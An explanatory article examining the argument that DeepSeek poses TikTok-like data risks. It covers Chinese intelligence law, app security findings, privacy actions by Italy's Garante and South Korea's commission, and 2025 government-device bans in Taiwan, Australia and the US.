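# The TikTok analogy and the 2025 government bans on DeepSeek

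## The argument that DeepSeek poses the same data risk as TikTok

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, owned by the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer. Its main products are large language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, a model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 at a far lower cost. By 27 January its free chatbot app had reached the top of Apple's US download chart, and *From TikTok to DeepSeek* (Xu, 2025) counted 51 other countries where it did the same.

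American politicians compared DeepSeek with TikTok almost at once. TikTok is a short-video app owned by another Chinese company, ByteDance, and Congress had voted the year before to force its sale. Senator John Curtis, a Utah Republican, called DeepSeek "TikTok on steroids" during a confirmation hearing, according to BGR's *DeepSeek is ‘TikTok on steroids,’ lawmaker says* (2025). In early February, Josh Gottheimer, a Democrat, and Darin LaHood, a Republican, introduced a House bill to bar DeepSeek from government devices. "We've seen China's playbook before with TikTok," Gottheimer said. Such statements rely on the TikTok analogy, which holds that governments should restrict DeepSeek for the reason they gave against TikTok, that user data can reach the Chinese state. The analogy has lasted, and a US order of late July 2026 bars DeepSeek from federal agencies. The order became public on 19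 October, according to TechSpot's *US bans DeepSeek from federal agencies, prompting angry response from China*.

The name DeepSeek covers both a hosted service and a set of open weights. The hosted service is the company's own app, website and programming interface (API), which run on DeepSeek's servers. Those servers receive every prompt, meaning the text or file that a user gives to the chatbot. The open weights are the models' numerical parameters, which DeepSeek publishes under a permissive licence and which anyone can download and run. Christakis points out in *DeepSeek and the China data question* that an organisation running the weights on its own machines sends no prompts to China. TikTok has no equivalent of the open weights, so the TikTok analogy is an argument about the hosted service.

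### The TikTok precedent

Sifaoui (2026) recounts in *The USA national security framing of platform governance* that the US government first kept TikTok off government devices and only later asked whether ordinary regulation could manage the risk for the whole country. In 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which required ByteDance to sell TikTok or lose the US market. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025. Elliott (2025), in *Future of DeepSeek, Like TikTok, May Come Down to Trump's Whims*, cited both surveillance and propaganda as the reasons, but the Court held that the government's concern about data collection from some 170 million American users was enough to justify the law, regardless of the fear that Beijing might steer what those users watched.

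President Trump declined to enforce the law and granted a 75-day reprieve, then several more. In January 2026 ByteDance partly sold the US app, moving it into a joint venture controlled by mostly American investors, including Oracle, and keeping a stake of just under 20 per cent.

Officials never had to show that the Chinese government had misused TikTok's data. In Sifaoui's account of the American position, "the existence of lawful compulsion matters more than evidence of misuse". The case against DeepSeek uses the same standard of proof as the case against TikTok, and much of the disagreement below is about whether to accept that standard.

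### The argument in five premises

1. The hosted service collects sensitive data.
2. The data goes to China.
3. Chinese law lets the state obtain it.
4. The state could use it to do harm.
5. No milder measure than a restriction is enough.

### What the service collects

The claim about data collection is the easiest to establish. DeepSeek's privacy policy in January 2025 covered chat and search history, device details, IP addresses, keystroke patterns and activity from other apps, according to Michigan Public's *International regulators probe how DeepSeek is using data*, a report from the US radio network NPR. The radio station WLS-AM quoted the clause on what users supply, which included prompts, audio input and uploaded files. In the current version, dated 10 February 2026, DeepSeek (2026) asks users not to enter sensitive personal data. It also reserves the right to train its models on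 what users enter, and keeps that input for as long as the account exists.

A request of that kind is unlikely to change much, because people use chatbots for company strategy, personal finances and health. Stewart Baker, a former senior official at the Department of Homeland Security and the National Security Agency, says DeepSeek "raises all of the TikTok concerns" and also involves information of greater personal and national-security significance (Tau, 2025, *DeepSeek could send sensitive user information to Chinese state-owned telecoms company*, Associated Press).

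Privacy advocates replied that American chatbots collect the same data. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center told TIME that the concerns about DeepSeek were valid but that "all of those are present in U.S. AI products, too". Ben Winters of the Consumer Federation of America agreed and expected US firms to use DeepSeek's rise as an excuse to escape regulation. Angela Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, told Michigan Public that OpenAI had also faced investigations in the European Union.

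DeepSeek's data collection does not set it apart from its American rivals, so an official who cites keystroke logging as though it did has a weak case. The strongest argument against DeepSeek is about who can demand the data afterwards. DFRLab's *TikTok* (2024), a study of the earlier dispute, found that foreign ownership was not a threat in itself, but that Beijing had a unique "legal and extra-legal ability" to make companies headquartered in China comply. The argument therefore has to rest on where the data goes and what the law there permits.

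### Where the data goes

DeepSeek's own privacy policies are the best evidence that it stores user data in China. In the policy of 14 February 2025, DeepSeek (2025) told users that it kept their information on servers in the People's Republic of China. The current wording is more direct: "we directly collect, process and store your Personal Data" there. Christakis says the earliest version, from December 2024, did not mention storage, but TIME quoted a sentence about "secure servers located in the People's Republic of China" in late January 2025, and BGR reproduced the same passage. These two reports suggest that the location was public knowledge when the first bans arrived.

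Two technical investigations added to the alarm in the first week of February, and the press and politicians overstated both. In the first, NowSecure (2025), a Chicago company that screens mobile apps, ran DeepSeek's iPhone app on real devices and monitored its traffic. The developers had turned off App Transport Security, Apple's built-in protection against unencrypted connections, and the app sent some registration and device data without encryption. In one place it used triple DES, an obsolete cipher, with the key written into the app, where anyone who takes the app apart can find it. The app also sent device and performance data to Volcengine, a cloud platform owned by ByteDance.

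BGR combined these findings into the claim that DeepSeek sent unencrypted data from iPhones and Android phones to ByteDance servers in China. However, NowSecure's examples of unencrypted traffic went to a different domain, fengkongcloud.com, while the Volcengine addresses on its list use encrypted connections, as do the addresses that carry the chats. NowSecure traced only one Volcengine address, which led to a machine in the United States on an American telecoms company's network, but it warned that a Chinese owner could still access data held there. It had not finished examining the Android app, and it told KrebsOnSecurity (2025) that it did not know whether ByteDance was only selling DeepSeek a cloud service or receiving the data for its own purposes. South Korea's privacy regulator later addressed the link between DeepSeek and ByteDance too.

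Unencrypted traffic is a real fault, but it differs somewhat from the one the TikTok analogy describes, since it exposes users to anyone on the network path. NowSecure did give a Chinese example, saying that the hacking group Salt Typhoon, which had broken into US internet providers in late 2024, could have read or altered such traffic. The same goes for a database containing chat histories that the security firm Wiz found open to the internet on 29 January, which an intelligence service could have read without a law compelling DeepSeek to hand it over.

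The second investigation, by the Canadian company Feroot Security, examined DeepSeek's website. Feroot decoded heavily disguised script on the login page and found links to computer systems of China Mobile, a state-owned telecoms operator that US regulators had barred from the American market in 2019. Tau reports that the Associated Press took the code to two academic security experts, Joel Reardon at Calgary and Serge Egelman at Berkeley, who confirmed the links. But neither Feroot nor the academics saw any data pass to China Mobile when they tested logins in North America. Reardon thought the code probably became active for some users or some login methods, and nobody could rule that out. Gottheimer went much further on the same evidence, claiming proof that the Chinese Communist Party was using DeepSeek "to steal the sensitive data of US citizens".

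None of this weakens the premise much. Even if the China Mobile code never ran outside China and ByteDance only rented out computing capacity, DeepSeek would still receive prompts in China in the normal course of business.

### What Chinese law allows

Proponents of this argument usually cite the *National Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China* (2017), which China's legislature, the National People's Congress, passed that June. Article 7 obliges every organisation and citizen to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with the law". Article 14 lets the intelligence agencies require such help. Under Article 28, anyone who obstructs their lawful work risks dismissal, up to fifteen days' detention or prosecution.

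The Jamestown Foundation's *TikTok a threat to US national security* (2024) gives Article 7 of China's National Intelligence Law its strongest reading, as a ban on withholding data from the intelligence agencies. Many officials have drawn the same inference, though the article does not mention data or withholding. Tanner (2017), in *Beijing's New National Intelligence Law*, reached a similar conclusion more cautiously, noting that the law does not define "intelligence", gives nobody an explicit right to refuse, and does not distinguish obstructing the agencies from merely failing to help them. A company that receives an improper demand has no stated procedure for suspending it and may be able to complain only to the agency that made it. American firms, by contrast, have repeatedly sued over their own government's intelligence requests.

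In 2024, Jeremy Daum of the translation project China Law Translate argued for a narrower reading, doubting that Article 7 was ever meant to make companies gather or share information. The article has no penalty of its own, since the law's penalties are for obstruction. The phrase "in accordance with the law" may make it subject to other statutes, including China's law on personal information. Article 11 describes the information the agencies are to collect as information about foreign-linked conduct that endangers China, a description that hardly fits an ordinary American user's chat history. Daum's reading has some support in Article 8, which requires respect for human rights and lawful interests, and Article 19, which forbids the agencies to exceed their powers.

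Daum did not conclude that the data was safe. Even under the narrow reading of Article 7, China could still spy, and a Chinese company would still find it hard to refuse a direct request from the security services. For a risk assessment, that is largely enough to sustain the premise, though it then rests more on the Chinese state's power over Chinese companies than on the wording of Article 7.

The argument is also easier to make about DeepSeek than about TikTok. With TikTok, lawyers could dispute whether Chinese law reached data that a foreign subsidiary held abroad. DeepSeek's privacy policy names a Hangzhou company as the party responsible for the data, and the servers are in China. Tom's Guide's *DeepSeek AI collects your keystrokes and may never delete them* noted that the terms of service fall under mainland Chinese law. The US National Counterintelligence and Security Center had already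 warned that recent Chinese laws gave Beijing wider grounds for accessing data held in China, even by American firms (NCSC, 2023).

### What the state could do with it

Samm Sacks, who studies Chinese cybersecurity policy at Yale, told Michigan Public that chatbot data in aggregate could give insight into a population and help with phishing or manipulation campaigns. NowSecure gave an example involving individual users, in which two people ask DeepSeek the same question about which elements commonly go into nanoparticles. A few device details make the first look like a student writing a research paper, while the second is using a new iPad on FirstNet, the US network for emergency services, and so becomes a plausible target for espionage. NowSecure called the example contrived, and nobody has shown that such sorting takes place.

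The main weakness of the claim about harm is the lack of public evidence. At the end of January 2025, Michigan Public found no public report that Chinese officials had used DeepSeek to obtain Americans' personal information, and called the fears hypothetical. About a year later, Christakis still wrote of "potential access" by Chinese authorities, about which DeepSeek had offered no transparency. Defenders of the restrictions answer that secret access would leave little public trace, and that a government should not wait for proof. This argument is reasonable for a ministry deciding what its staff may install, but it is a less satisfying ground for telling private citizens what they may use, because no evidence could ever count against it.

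Sacks raised a second doubt, that China was "already highly capable" of getting Americans' data without DeepSeek. Chinese hackers had breached the US Treasury in December 2024 and had spied on Americans' calls and texts through the telecoms networks, and data brokers sell large amounts of personal information to almost anyone. The app may therefore add little to what China can learn about someone who types in recipes. It could add considerably more if an official pastes in a draft memo, since no broker sells that. Sacks likewise advised people with government jobs or sensitive information to avoid the app altogether.

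### Whether something milder would do

The support that the last premise needs depends on the restriction. A ban on government devices is fairly mild, since private use stays lawful and staff lose only one of several chatbots. A nationwide ban like the one on TikTok needs much stronger justification.

Sacks opposed the wider measure, arguing that the United States would do better with a general privacy law. It has none at the federal level, and in the meantime it is "playing Whack-A-Mole with this rotating cast of apps from China". A general law would also bind American companies and could limit what brokers have to sell. Europe's experience suggests that such a law would not be enough alone. The European Union has one, but DeepSeek at first said that it did not apply to the company. Regulators rejected that position, but according to Christakis, DeepSeek has kept collecting Europeans' data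 directly into China and offers them no local storage. Sifaoui notes that TikTok expanded its data collection in Europe under the same rules. A privacy law can limit what a company collects, but it has little effect on what a foreign state later demands from that company.

Xu, a technology writer and former China reporter, suspected another motive. In Xu's view, American policymakers support open markets while American companies lead, then invoke national security once a foreign competitor appears. Xu argued that if Congress used the TikTok law against DeepSeek, it would end up banning any Chinese app that became popular, and the United States would build a "Great Firewall of its own". Statements by advocates of restriction give this suspicion some support. LaHood's statement on the device bill opened with the technology race against China. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House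 committee on China, objected both to the national security risk and to China's use of American technology to "advance their A.I. ambitions", Elliott reported.

Mixed motives do not make the premises false, though. Prompts go to China whether or not OpenAI profits from a ban, and a rule about government phones protects very little of OpenAI's market. Xu's objection does count against a nationwide ban, because the commercial stakes are large and the security benefit would come from protecting users whose chats may interest nobody.

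NowSecure urged organisations to delete the DeepSeek app, but in the same report it suggested that they run DeepSeek's model on their own machines or use a copy that Microsoft hosts. TikTok's critics never had such a remedy. If it works, the claim that no measure milder than a ban is enough applies only to DeepSeek's own hosted service, not to the model.

### Where the two apps differ

The data storage argument against TikTok applies more strongly to DeepSeek. TikTok had spent heavily to move its American users' data to Oracle's servers in the United States, and the US government still judged the arrangement inadequate. DeepSeek has made no comparable offer to American users.

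The two apps also collect different kinds of content. TikTok infers a person's interests from what they watch and for how long, which is revealing in bulk but mostly indirect. Chatbot users often disclose information directly in their prompts, such as a symptom, a contract clause or a piece of source code. Douglas Schmidt, a computing dean at William & Mary, told TIME that TikTok's data was "largely benign or generic", while the owner of a chatbot gets a much deeper view of its users' personalities and hopes. Schmidt probably understates what viewing habits reveal, and TikTok had far more American users and years of their history. But prompts are the greater worry for a government or a company, because they can contain the text of confidential documents.

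The comparison is weakest on influence. TikTok's recommendation system chooses what people see next without their asking, and viewers have no practical way to notice a video that never appeared. DeepSeek answers questions, and its censorship is often conspicuous. Michigan Public reported that when NPR asked about Taiwan's sovereignty, the chatbot began an answer and then deleted it, and when asked about the Tiananmen Square massacre, it suggested talking about something else. Some of this censorship persists in the downloaded weights. A subtle slant in ordinary answers would be harder to spot than a refusal. Still, these concerns are about the chatbot's output, while the Supreme Court upheld the TikTok law because of concerns about data collection.

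The last difference is the remedy. Congress wanted a sale because ByteDance could hand over TikTok's American business, which would then be less exposed to Chinese law. DeepSeek's service has no separate part to sell, and in Europe, at least, Christakis finds no local company between users and DeepSeek in Hangzhou. A buyer would hardly need one, because any American cloud company can already download the weights and offer the same model from its own servers, without going through years of negotiation as ByteDance did or paying DeepSeek.

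## What the privacy regulators in Italy and South Korea did

Italy and South Korea both restricted DeepSeek for the general public in early 2025 under privacy law. A privacy regulator checks whether a company told people what it would do with their data, had a lawful reason for doing it and kept the data safe. It can apply the same tests to a company from California, and it does not have to decide whether China is a threat. A data-protection order against a company rests on specific breaches, which the company can contest in court or correct. A government, however, can ban DeepSeek from its own devices without showing that DeepSeek broke any rule, and DeepSeek cannot get that ban lifted just by rewriting its privacy policy.

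### Italy's order

The Italian case began with a complaint from the consumer organisation Altroconsumo, according to D'Ottavio's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. On 28 January 2025 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, wrote to the two companies behind the chatbot, one in Hangzhou and one in Beijing. A press release from that day, Garante Privacy's *IA* (2025), lists its questions: which personal data the companies collected, from what sources, for what purposes and on what legal basis, whether they kept it on servers in China, and what they used to train their models. If they had scraped personal data from the web, they had to explain how they informed the people concerned. The Garante gave them 20 days to reply.

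DeepSeek replied within two days but left the main questions unanswered. It said that it had not entered the Italian market and had no plans to, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, did not apply to it. The GDPR applies to companies outside Europe if they offer a service to people inside it. Under its preamble, the fact that a website can be reached from Europe is not enough to prove such an offer, which gave DeepSeek's position some support as far as its website was concerned. But its app had been in the Italian stores until that week, and when the Garante checked on 30 January, people who had already registered could still use the service. The Garante concluded that DeepSeek was undoubtedly serving people in Italy.

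It issued its order the same day, in Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025). The legal basis was Article 58(2)(f) of the GDPR, which allows a regulator to limit or ban a company's handling of personal data. The order took effect as soon as DeepSeek received it, and covered the data of everyone in Italy. The Garante found these breaches:

- DeepSeek had not cooperated with the authority (Article 31).
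- Its privacy policy was only in English and left out required information (Articles 12 to 14).
- The policy did not give a precise legal basis for each use of the data (Article 6).
- These gaps made it harder for people to exercise their rights over their data (Chapter III).
- DeepSeek stored the data in China, in violation of the GDPR's safeguards (Article 32, on security).
- It had appointed no representative in the EU (Article 27).

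Only the finding about storage concerns China. The Garante made it in a single sentence citing DeepSeek's privacy policy, and did not mention Chinese intelligence law or explain what made the storage insecure. Romano notes in *Data Sovereignty and AI Regulation* that the Garante also did not rule on the GDPR's separate rules for sending data abroad. Those rules seem a more obvious basis for a finding. The European Commission has not recognised China's data protection as adequate, so a company sending data there needs another safeguard, such as standard contractual clauses.

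One member of the Garante's panel was blunter in an interview that D'Ottavio quotes, describing data protection as "subordinated to state control in China". So the regulators probably had the worry behind the TikTok analogy in mind, but they did not argue it in the order. They had also taken similar action against OpenAI's ChatGPT in 2023, so it is hard to read the DeepSeek case as a policy about China.

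### What the order could not stop

Garante Privacy announced in its press release on the order, *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), that it was blocking DeepSeek, but this overstated the order's effect. DeepSeek had already withdrawn the app from the Italian stores, voluntarily by its own account, so the main obstacle for new users was in place before the order. The website stayed up, and the app kept working on phones that already had it.

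The Garante then wrote to Aiip, an association of internet providers that does not include the largest ones, to point out the violation. It did not ask them to block the site, because Italian law gave it no power to do so, as Longo reported in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)*. Italian providers must block illegal betting sites and pirated football streams, but no equivalent law covers privacy. Aiip's members blocked nothing. The Garante told Longo's newspaper, Il Sole 24 Ore, that without that power "it becomes impossible to enforce our measures". Ignoring the order carries criminal penalties and fines, but DeepSeek has no premises outside China, so it is difficult to punish.

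DeepSeek's dealings with another Italian authority make its denial look even odder. In April 2025 the competition authority, AGCM, opened a consumer-protection case over whether DeepSeek warned users clearly enough that its chatbot can make things up. This time the company cooperated, attending a hearing and telling the authority that its chat page had been accessible from Italy since November 2023.

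AGCM (2025) closed the case that December without finding an infringement, after DeepSeek promised warnings in Italian and a full translation of its terms, shown by default to users with Italian internet addresses. When AGCM tested the chatbot on 10 December, more than ten months after the Garante's order, it answered in Italian. AGCM thus approved the wording of DeepSeek's registration page while the Garante's order still forbade the company to process Italians' data.

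The investigation the Garante opened alongside its order appears to be unfinished. *Relazione annuale Garante Privacy*, a July 2026 Punto Informatico article on the authority's annual report, lists the order among the authority's 2025 work and mentions no outcome.

### South Korea's inspection

South Korea's regulator, the Personal Information Protection Commission, secured much more cooperation from DeepSeek than Italy's did. DeepSeek launched its app in South Korea in January 2025, and the commission soon began an inspection. DeepSeek admitted that it had not fully complied with Korean privacy law and halted new downloads from 15 February. A Reuters report carried by GDN Online said the commission suspended the downloads, but Asia Business Daily reported more precisely that the commission recommended a suspension and DeepSeek accepted. The website remained available, according to Benzinga.

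On 24 April the commission announced its findings, the first that any country had made public about DeepSeek. It found that the company had sent Korean users' data to businesses in China and the United States without their consent. MLex's *DeepSeek urged to rectify South Korea privacy lapses over data transfers* (2025) reports that there were four or five recipients and that the data included device, network and app information as well as prompts. The commission did not object to foreign transfers as such. Nam Seok, who led the investigation, said that ChatGPT and other chatbots also send data abroad, and that DeepSeek's fault was failing to inform users or get their permission, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information* (2025).

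The prompts went to Beijing Volcano Engine Technology, the ByteDance affiliate behind the Volcengine platform. NowSecure had seen DeepSeek's iPhone app send device data to Volcengine. DeepSeek gave the commission documents on the transfers, which let it go further than outside testers and establish that Volcano Engine was also receiving the text of users' prompts. DeepSeek answered that Volcano Engine was legally separate from ByteDance, and that DeepSeek needed the transfers to improve security and the user interface. The commission replied that neither purpose required sending whole prompts. DeepSeek stopped sending them on 10 April.

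Volcano Engine's status as a separate legal entity matters little, because subsidiaries are normally separate legal entities and their parents still control them. Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months* calls Volcano Engine a ByteDance subsidiary. But the connection with TikTok's owner also matters less than it might seem. DeepSeek's own servers were already in China, so copying the prompts to a second Chinese company gave the state another place to request them but no new legal power to do so. The commission also did not report that ByteDance had used the prompts for its own purposes.

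The inspection also cast doubt on the keystroke clause in DeepSeek's privacy policy, which some officials cited as proof of keystroke logging. DeepSeek told the commission that it had never collected keystroke patterns in any country and had included the clause prematurely, while still designing the service. It then removed the clause. DeepSeek's account does not prove that it never logged keystrokes.

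DeepSeek made several other changes during the inspection. From 17 March it let users opt out of having their input used to train its models, as its competitors already did. On 28 March it submitted a new privacy policy. It also introduced an age check. The company had previously claimed not to collect data from children under 14 but had no way to verify users' ages, according to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025).

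In its corrective recommendations, the commission told DeepSeek to secure a legal basis for its transfers abroad, delete the prompts already sent to Volcano Engine and publish a privacy policy in Korean. It also advised the company to delete children's data, improve its security and appoint a representative in South Korea. Corrective recommendations are not binding in themselves, but if a company accepts them within ten days, they count as a formal correction order and the company must report on its progress within 60 days.

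Nam said that DeepSeek could decide when to bring the app back, and downloads resumed on 28 April, four days after the findings. In the new policy's section for Korea, DeepSeek disclosed that it would send data to four foreign recipients, three in China and one in the United States, and that users could refuse the transfer. Asia Business Daily reported that DeepSeek had accepted only part of what the commission wanted. An official told the paper that the commission had not yet verified that the prompts at Volcano Engine had been deleted.

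Digital Policy Alert's *Personal Information Protection Commission issued corrective measures regarding DeepSeek’s data processing practices* lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert, the commission issued its last finding, on the suspension and the corrections, during the final round of a competition for good examples of public administration, so it evidently regarded the case as a success.

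The commission acted against DeepSeek again the following September, when it told the company and four others to improve how they handle privacy enquiries. All five had done badly in an assessment the year before. DeepSeek had answered Korean users in Chinese, according to NewsTomato's *개인정보 문의에 외국어 회신…개보위, 뤼튼·오픈AI 등 개선권고* (2026). Tesla's Korean arm had answered in English, and the Korean AI company Wrtn had not answered at all. OpenAI and Nike had referred callers to email addresses, but emails sent there went unanswered.

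### Two outcomes and the TikTok analogy

It is unclear why DeepSeek denied jurisdiction in Italy but cooperated in South Korea. The Garante acted two days after its first letter, in the week DeepSeek became famous, and the company may have had nobody ready to deal with European law. By that autumn, DeepSeek was negotiating with AGCM in Italy as well. The Korean approach achieved more. The commission found out where the data went, ended the transfer of prompts to Volcano Engine and got a new privacy policy, while the Garante has an order it cannot enforce against the website.

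The commission does not seem to have treated DeepSeek more harshly for being Chinese. It gave DeepSeek recommendations, whereas it imposed fines in other cases described in an article for IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. It fined the Chinese shopping site AliExpress 1.97 billion won for sending customers' details abroad without disclosure, and the American company Meta 21.6 billion won for inferring users' religious and political views. After the Korean company Kakao Pay passed 40 million users' data to China's Alipay, the commission imposed fines and ordered Alipay to erase the algorithm it had built with the data.

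The same regulator fined TikTok 10.3 billion won (about $7 million) in July 2026 for collecting data on people's behaviour from other companies' services to personalise advertisements, according to The Korea Times' *TikTok fined $7 mil. for unlawful collection of user data for ads* (2026). American internet companies collect data in similar ways, and the offence is very different from the case Congress made against TikTok.

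The Korean findings are good evidence for part of the TikTok analogy. They show that DeepSeek sent prompts to a second company in China, and they come from a regulator that had DeepSeek's own paperwork. They do not show that the Chinese state saw any of the data, which the commission had not set out to investigate. The Italian order adds little on either point, because DeepSeek told the Garante so little that the authority had to rely on the privacy policy even for the location of the servers.

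The two regulators also treated storage in China differently. The Garante considered it a breach of the GDPR's security rules, which translating the privacy policy would not fix. The Korean commission let the app return with three Chinese recipients on its list, and Nam said that DeepSeek would meet the standards of Korean law if it followed the recommendations. Someone who accepts the TikTok analogy will object, with some justification, that a user's consent does not bind the Chinese security services. South Korean ministries evidently saw that concern as a separate question, because they blocked DeepSeek on their own computers without waiting for the commission's findings.

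## The 2025 bans on government devices

A ban on government devices is a workplace rule. The state owns the phones and runs the network, so like any employer it can decide which software its staff may use there. It does not have to give DeepSeek a hearing first. The IT department uses its phone-management software to delete the app and its internet filter to block the website. Queensland Government's *DeepSeek products, applications and web services policy* (2025) includes both methods.

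Banning DeepSeek on government devices needs less proof than banning it for the public, because an unnecessary device ban does little harm, while nobody can retrieve a cabinet paper once an official has pasted it into DeepSeek. *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) records that Toyota, Samsung and Telstra also restricted DeepSeek at work.

News reports often made these measures sound like bans covering a whole population. The OECD's *Texas and Taiwan ban Chinese AI chatbot DeepSeek over security concerns* (2025) does so in its headline, though the summary beneath refers only to Texas state devices and Taiwanese public agencies. Packham's *Home Affairs warns infrastructure companies on DeepSeek dangers* (2025) grouped Italy's order with the Taiwanese and Texan measures as "similar bans". But Italy's order concerned the whole public's data, while none of the measures in this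 table stopped private citizens from using DeepSeek on their own phones and networks.

| Government | Date | Legal instrument | Who was bound | Stated ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | 31 January 2025, confirmed 3 February | Ministry notice under 2019 cybersecurity principles, then premier's ban | Central and local agencies, public schools, state enterprises, critical infrastructure | Data transfer abroad and leaks |
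| South Korea | Early February 2025 | Separate blocks by each ministry | Users of that ministry's computers | Privacy and data protection |
| Australia | 4 February 2025 | Direction 001-2025 | Federal departments and agencies | Data collection and foreign government directions |
| US Navy | 24 January 2025 | Email restating 2023 guidance | Navy personnel | Security and ethical concerns |
| Pentagon | 28 January 2025 | Network block | Users of its unclassified network | Keeping defence data off Chinese servers |
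| NASA | 31 January 2025 | Memo from chief AI officer | NASA personnel | Protecting agency data |
| US Commerce Department | By March 2025 | Emails to staff | Staff of some bureaus | Protecting department systems |
| Texas | By 1 February 2025 | Governor's order | Users of state devices | Data collection and infiltration of critical infrastructure |
| New York | February 2025 | Statewide device ban | Users of devices that the state's IT office manages | Foreign government surveillance |
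| Virginia | 11 February 2025 | Executive Order 46 | State agencies, boards and public universities | China Mobile code and weak encryption |
| US Congress | 18 December 2025 | Two sections of the annual defence act | Pentagon, intelligence agencies and their contractors | None given in either section |

### Taiwan and South Korea

Taiwan's ban was broader than most. On 31 January 2025 the Ministry of Digital Affairs said that government agencies should not use DeepSeek, and on 3 February Premier Cho Jung-tai prohibited it throughout government, which Free Malaysia Today's *Taiwan bans govt departments from using DeepSeek* (2025) described as a toughening of the language. The legal basis was a set of principles the cabinet adopted in 2019 to restrict products that endanger national cybersecurity. The ministry's *DeepSeek Prohibited in Government Agencies to Prevent Cybersecurity Risk* placed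 DeepSeek under them because it was a Chinese product that raised concerns about cross-border data transmission and leaks. The principles also require the authorities that supervise critical infrastructure to make its operators comply.

According to the Taipei Times (2025), Premier Cho also worried that DeepSeek might have breached copyright in gathering its training data, and that its answers were censored and biased. Neither concern is about where prompts are sent, so Taiwan's case for the ban was broader than the TikTok analogy. Lee Yen-hsiu, an opposition legislator, complained that the ministry had explained too little and that such a broad ban could hurt research and teaching. The government did let public universities and research institutes use DeepSeek with approval.

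Another opposition politician, Alex Tsai, called the ban "foolish beyond description". An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2025) on 14 February answered that similar bans abroad were "definitive proof that Taiwan made the correct decision". Those bans are poor proof because governments were citing one another, so there were fewer investigations than bans. Montana's attorney general listed Australia, South Korea and Taiwan as precedents in the memo banning DeepSeek at the Montana Department of Justice (2025). Several Australian states adopted the federal government's finding.

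South Korean ministries restricted DeepSeek individually, without a single order covering them all. The foreign and defence ministries were the first to act, and Christakis and Raj also list the interior and trade ministries. *Ministries restrict DeepSeek's AI service usage over privacy and data protection concerns* (Seong, Gu and colleagues, 2025) reported on 6 February that the environment ministry and the ministry for women and families had also imposed restrictions, while the education ministry had sent universities an advisory.

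The ministries blocked DeepSeek before the country's National Intelligence Service publicly criticized it. On 9 February the service accused DeepSeek of collecting excessive data, including users' typing patterns, and of sharing data with advertisers without limit. DeepSeek later denied the claim about typing patterns, but the blocks hardly depended on it, since DeepSeek openly stored users' prompts in China.

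### Australia

Australia justified its DeepSeek ban in almost the same words as its TikTok ban. On 4 February 2025 Stephanie Foster, the head of the Department of Home Affairs, issued Direction 001-2025, which required federal bodies to remove DeepSeek's products, apps and web services and prevent their use. According to InnovationAus' *DeepSeek banned from Australian government devices*, agencies had to manage the risks that DeepSeek collected a great deal of data and that the company could receive "extrajudicial directions from a foreign government" about that data, contrary to Australian law. The 2023 direction against TikTok used the same phrase, as JURIST's *Australia bans TikTok on government devices* (2023) shows.

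Every government, including the American one, can demand data from companies on its territory. Foster objected specifically to "extrajudicial" demands, which bypass a court. Tanner made a similar point, that a Chinese company has no clear procedure for contesting an intelligence agency's request.

Foster made the DeepSeek ban stricter than the TikTok one. Under the TikTok direction, an agency's chief security officer could approve the app for any "legitimate business reason". For DeepSeek, the reason must involve national security, regulation or law enforcement, and Startup Daily reported that exemptions are temporary. The DeepSeek direction applies to non-corporate Commonwealth entities, mainly departments and agencies. It did not cover the public broadcasters ABC and SBS or the national broadband company NBN, according to SBS's *Chinese AI app DeepSeek banned on all Australian government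 devices*.

Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke called the government's approach "country-agnostic". Justin Bassi, head of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, a security think tank, disputed this in Packham's report. He argued that the concern was specific to China, whose laws compel companies to share data with its intelligence services.

Burke had some support for the description "country-agnostic". Foster's reasoning referred to "a foreign government" without naming one, and the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Protective Security Directions under the PSPF* lists a ban on the Russian antivirus company Kaspersky from 21 February, less than three weeks after the DeepSeek ban. The description is fair for the test, but it is misleading for the decision, because the government could only apply the test to DeepSeek by making a judgement about China. Bassi was right to ask the government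 to defend that decision openly.

### US federal agencies

The first American measure that the press reported was a Navy email of 24 January 2025, which told personnel to avoid DeepSeek "in any capacity" because of security and ethical concerns about its origin and use. After CNBC published it, the Navy told Stars and Stripes (2025) that people had misread the email, which was a reminder of an existing rule against all "publicly accessible, open-source AI programs or systems". TechSpot reported that the rule dated from 2023 and also covered ChatGPT, so the Navy evidently used "open-source" to mean any tool open to the public. The email was therefore not really a ban on DeepSeek. Christakis and Raj call it a formal directive to the fleet, but a Navy official said it had first gone to fewer than 40 people.

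On 28 January, the Pentagon's Defense Information Systems Agency began blocking DeepSeek on the department's main unclassified network. Staff had already used the chatbot for about two days, and the block could not retrieve anything they had typed. Senator Ted Budd then wrote to the Pentagon's chief information officer to ask whether sensitive information had reached Chinese servers during that time, and whether every device was now free of the app (Budd, 2025).

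On 31 January NASA's chief AI officer prohibited personnel from sharing agency data with DeepSeek or accessing DeepSeek through NASA's networks. The administrators of the House of Representatives had told its staff the day before that DeepSeek was unauthorised, but their stated concern was that criminals were using it to spread malicious software, a danger that doesn't depend on where the company is based. Reuters' *US Commerce department bureaus ban China's DeepSeek on govt devices* (2025) described a mass email telling Commerce Department staff not to download or view anything related to DeepSeek on government equipment. Reuters could not determine how far the ban extended across the rest of the government.

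### What Congress passed

Gottheimer and LaHood modelled their House bill on the existing ban on TikTok on federal devices, according to ABC News' *House lawmakers push to ban AI app DeepSeek from US government devices*. Senator Jacky Rosen, a Nevada Democrat, introduced a companion bill on 27 February 2025. According to Congress Docket's *A bill to prohibit the use of DeepSeek by the executive agencies*, her bill would give the White House budget office 60 days to write rules requiring executive agencies to remove DeepSeek, with exceptions for law enforcement, national security and security research. Rosen's bill was still in committee in June 2026, as was the House bill in July. Both will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes them first.

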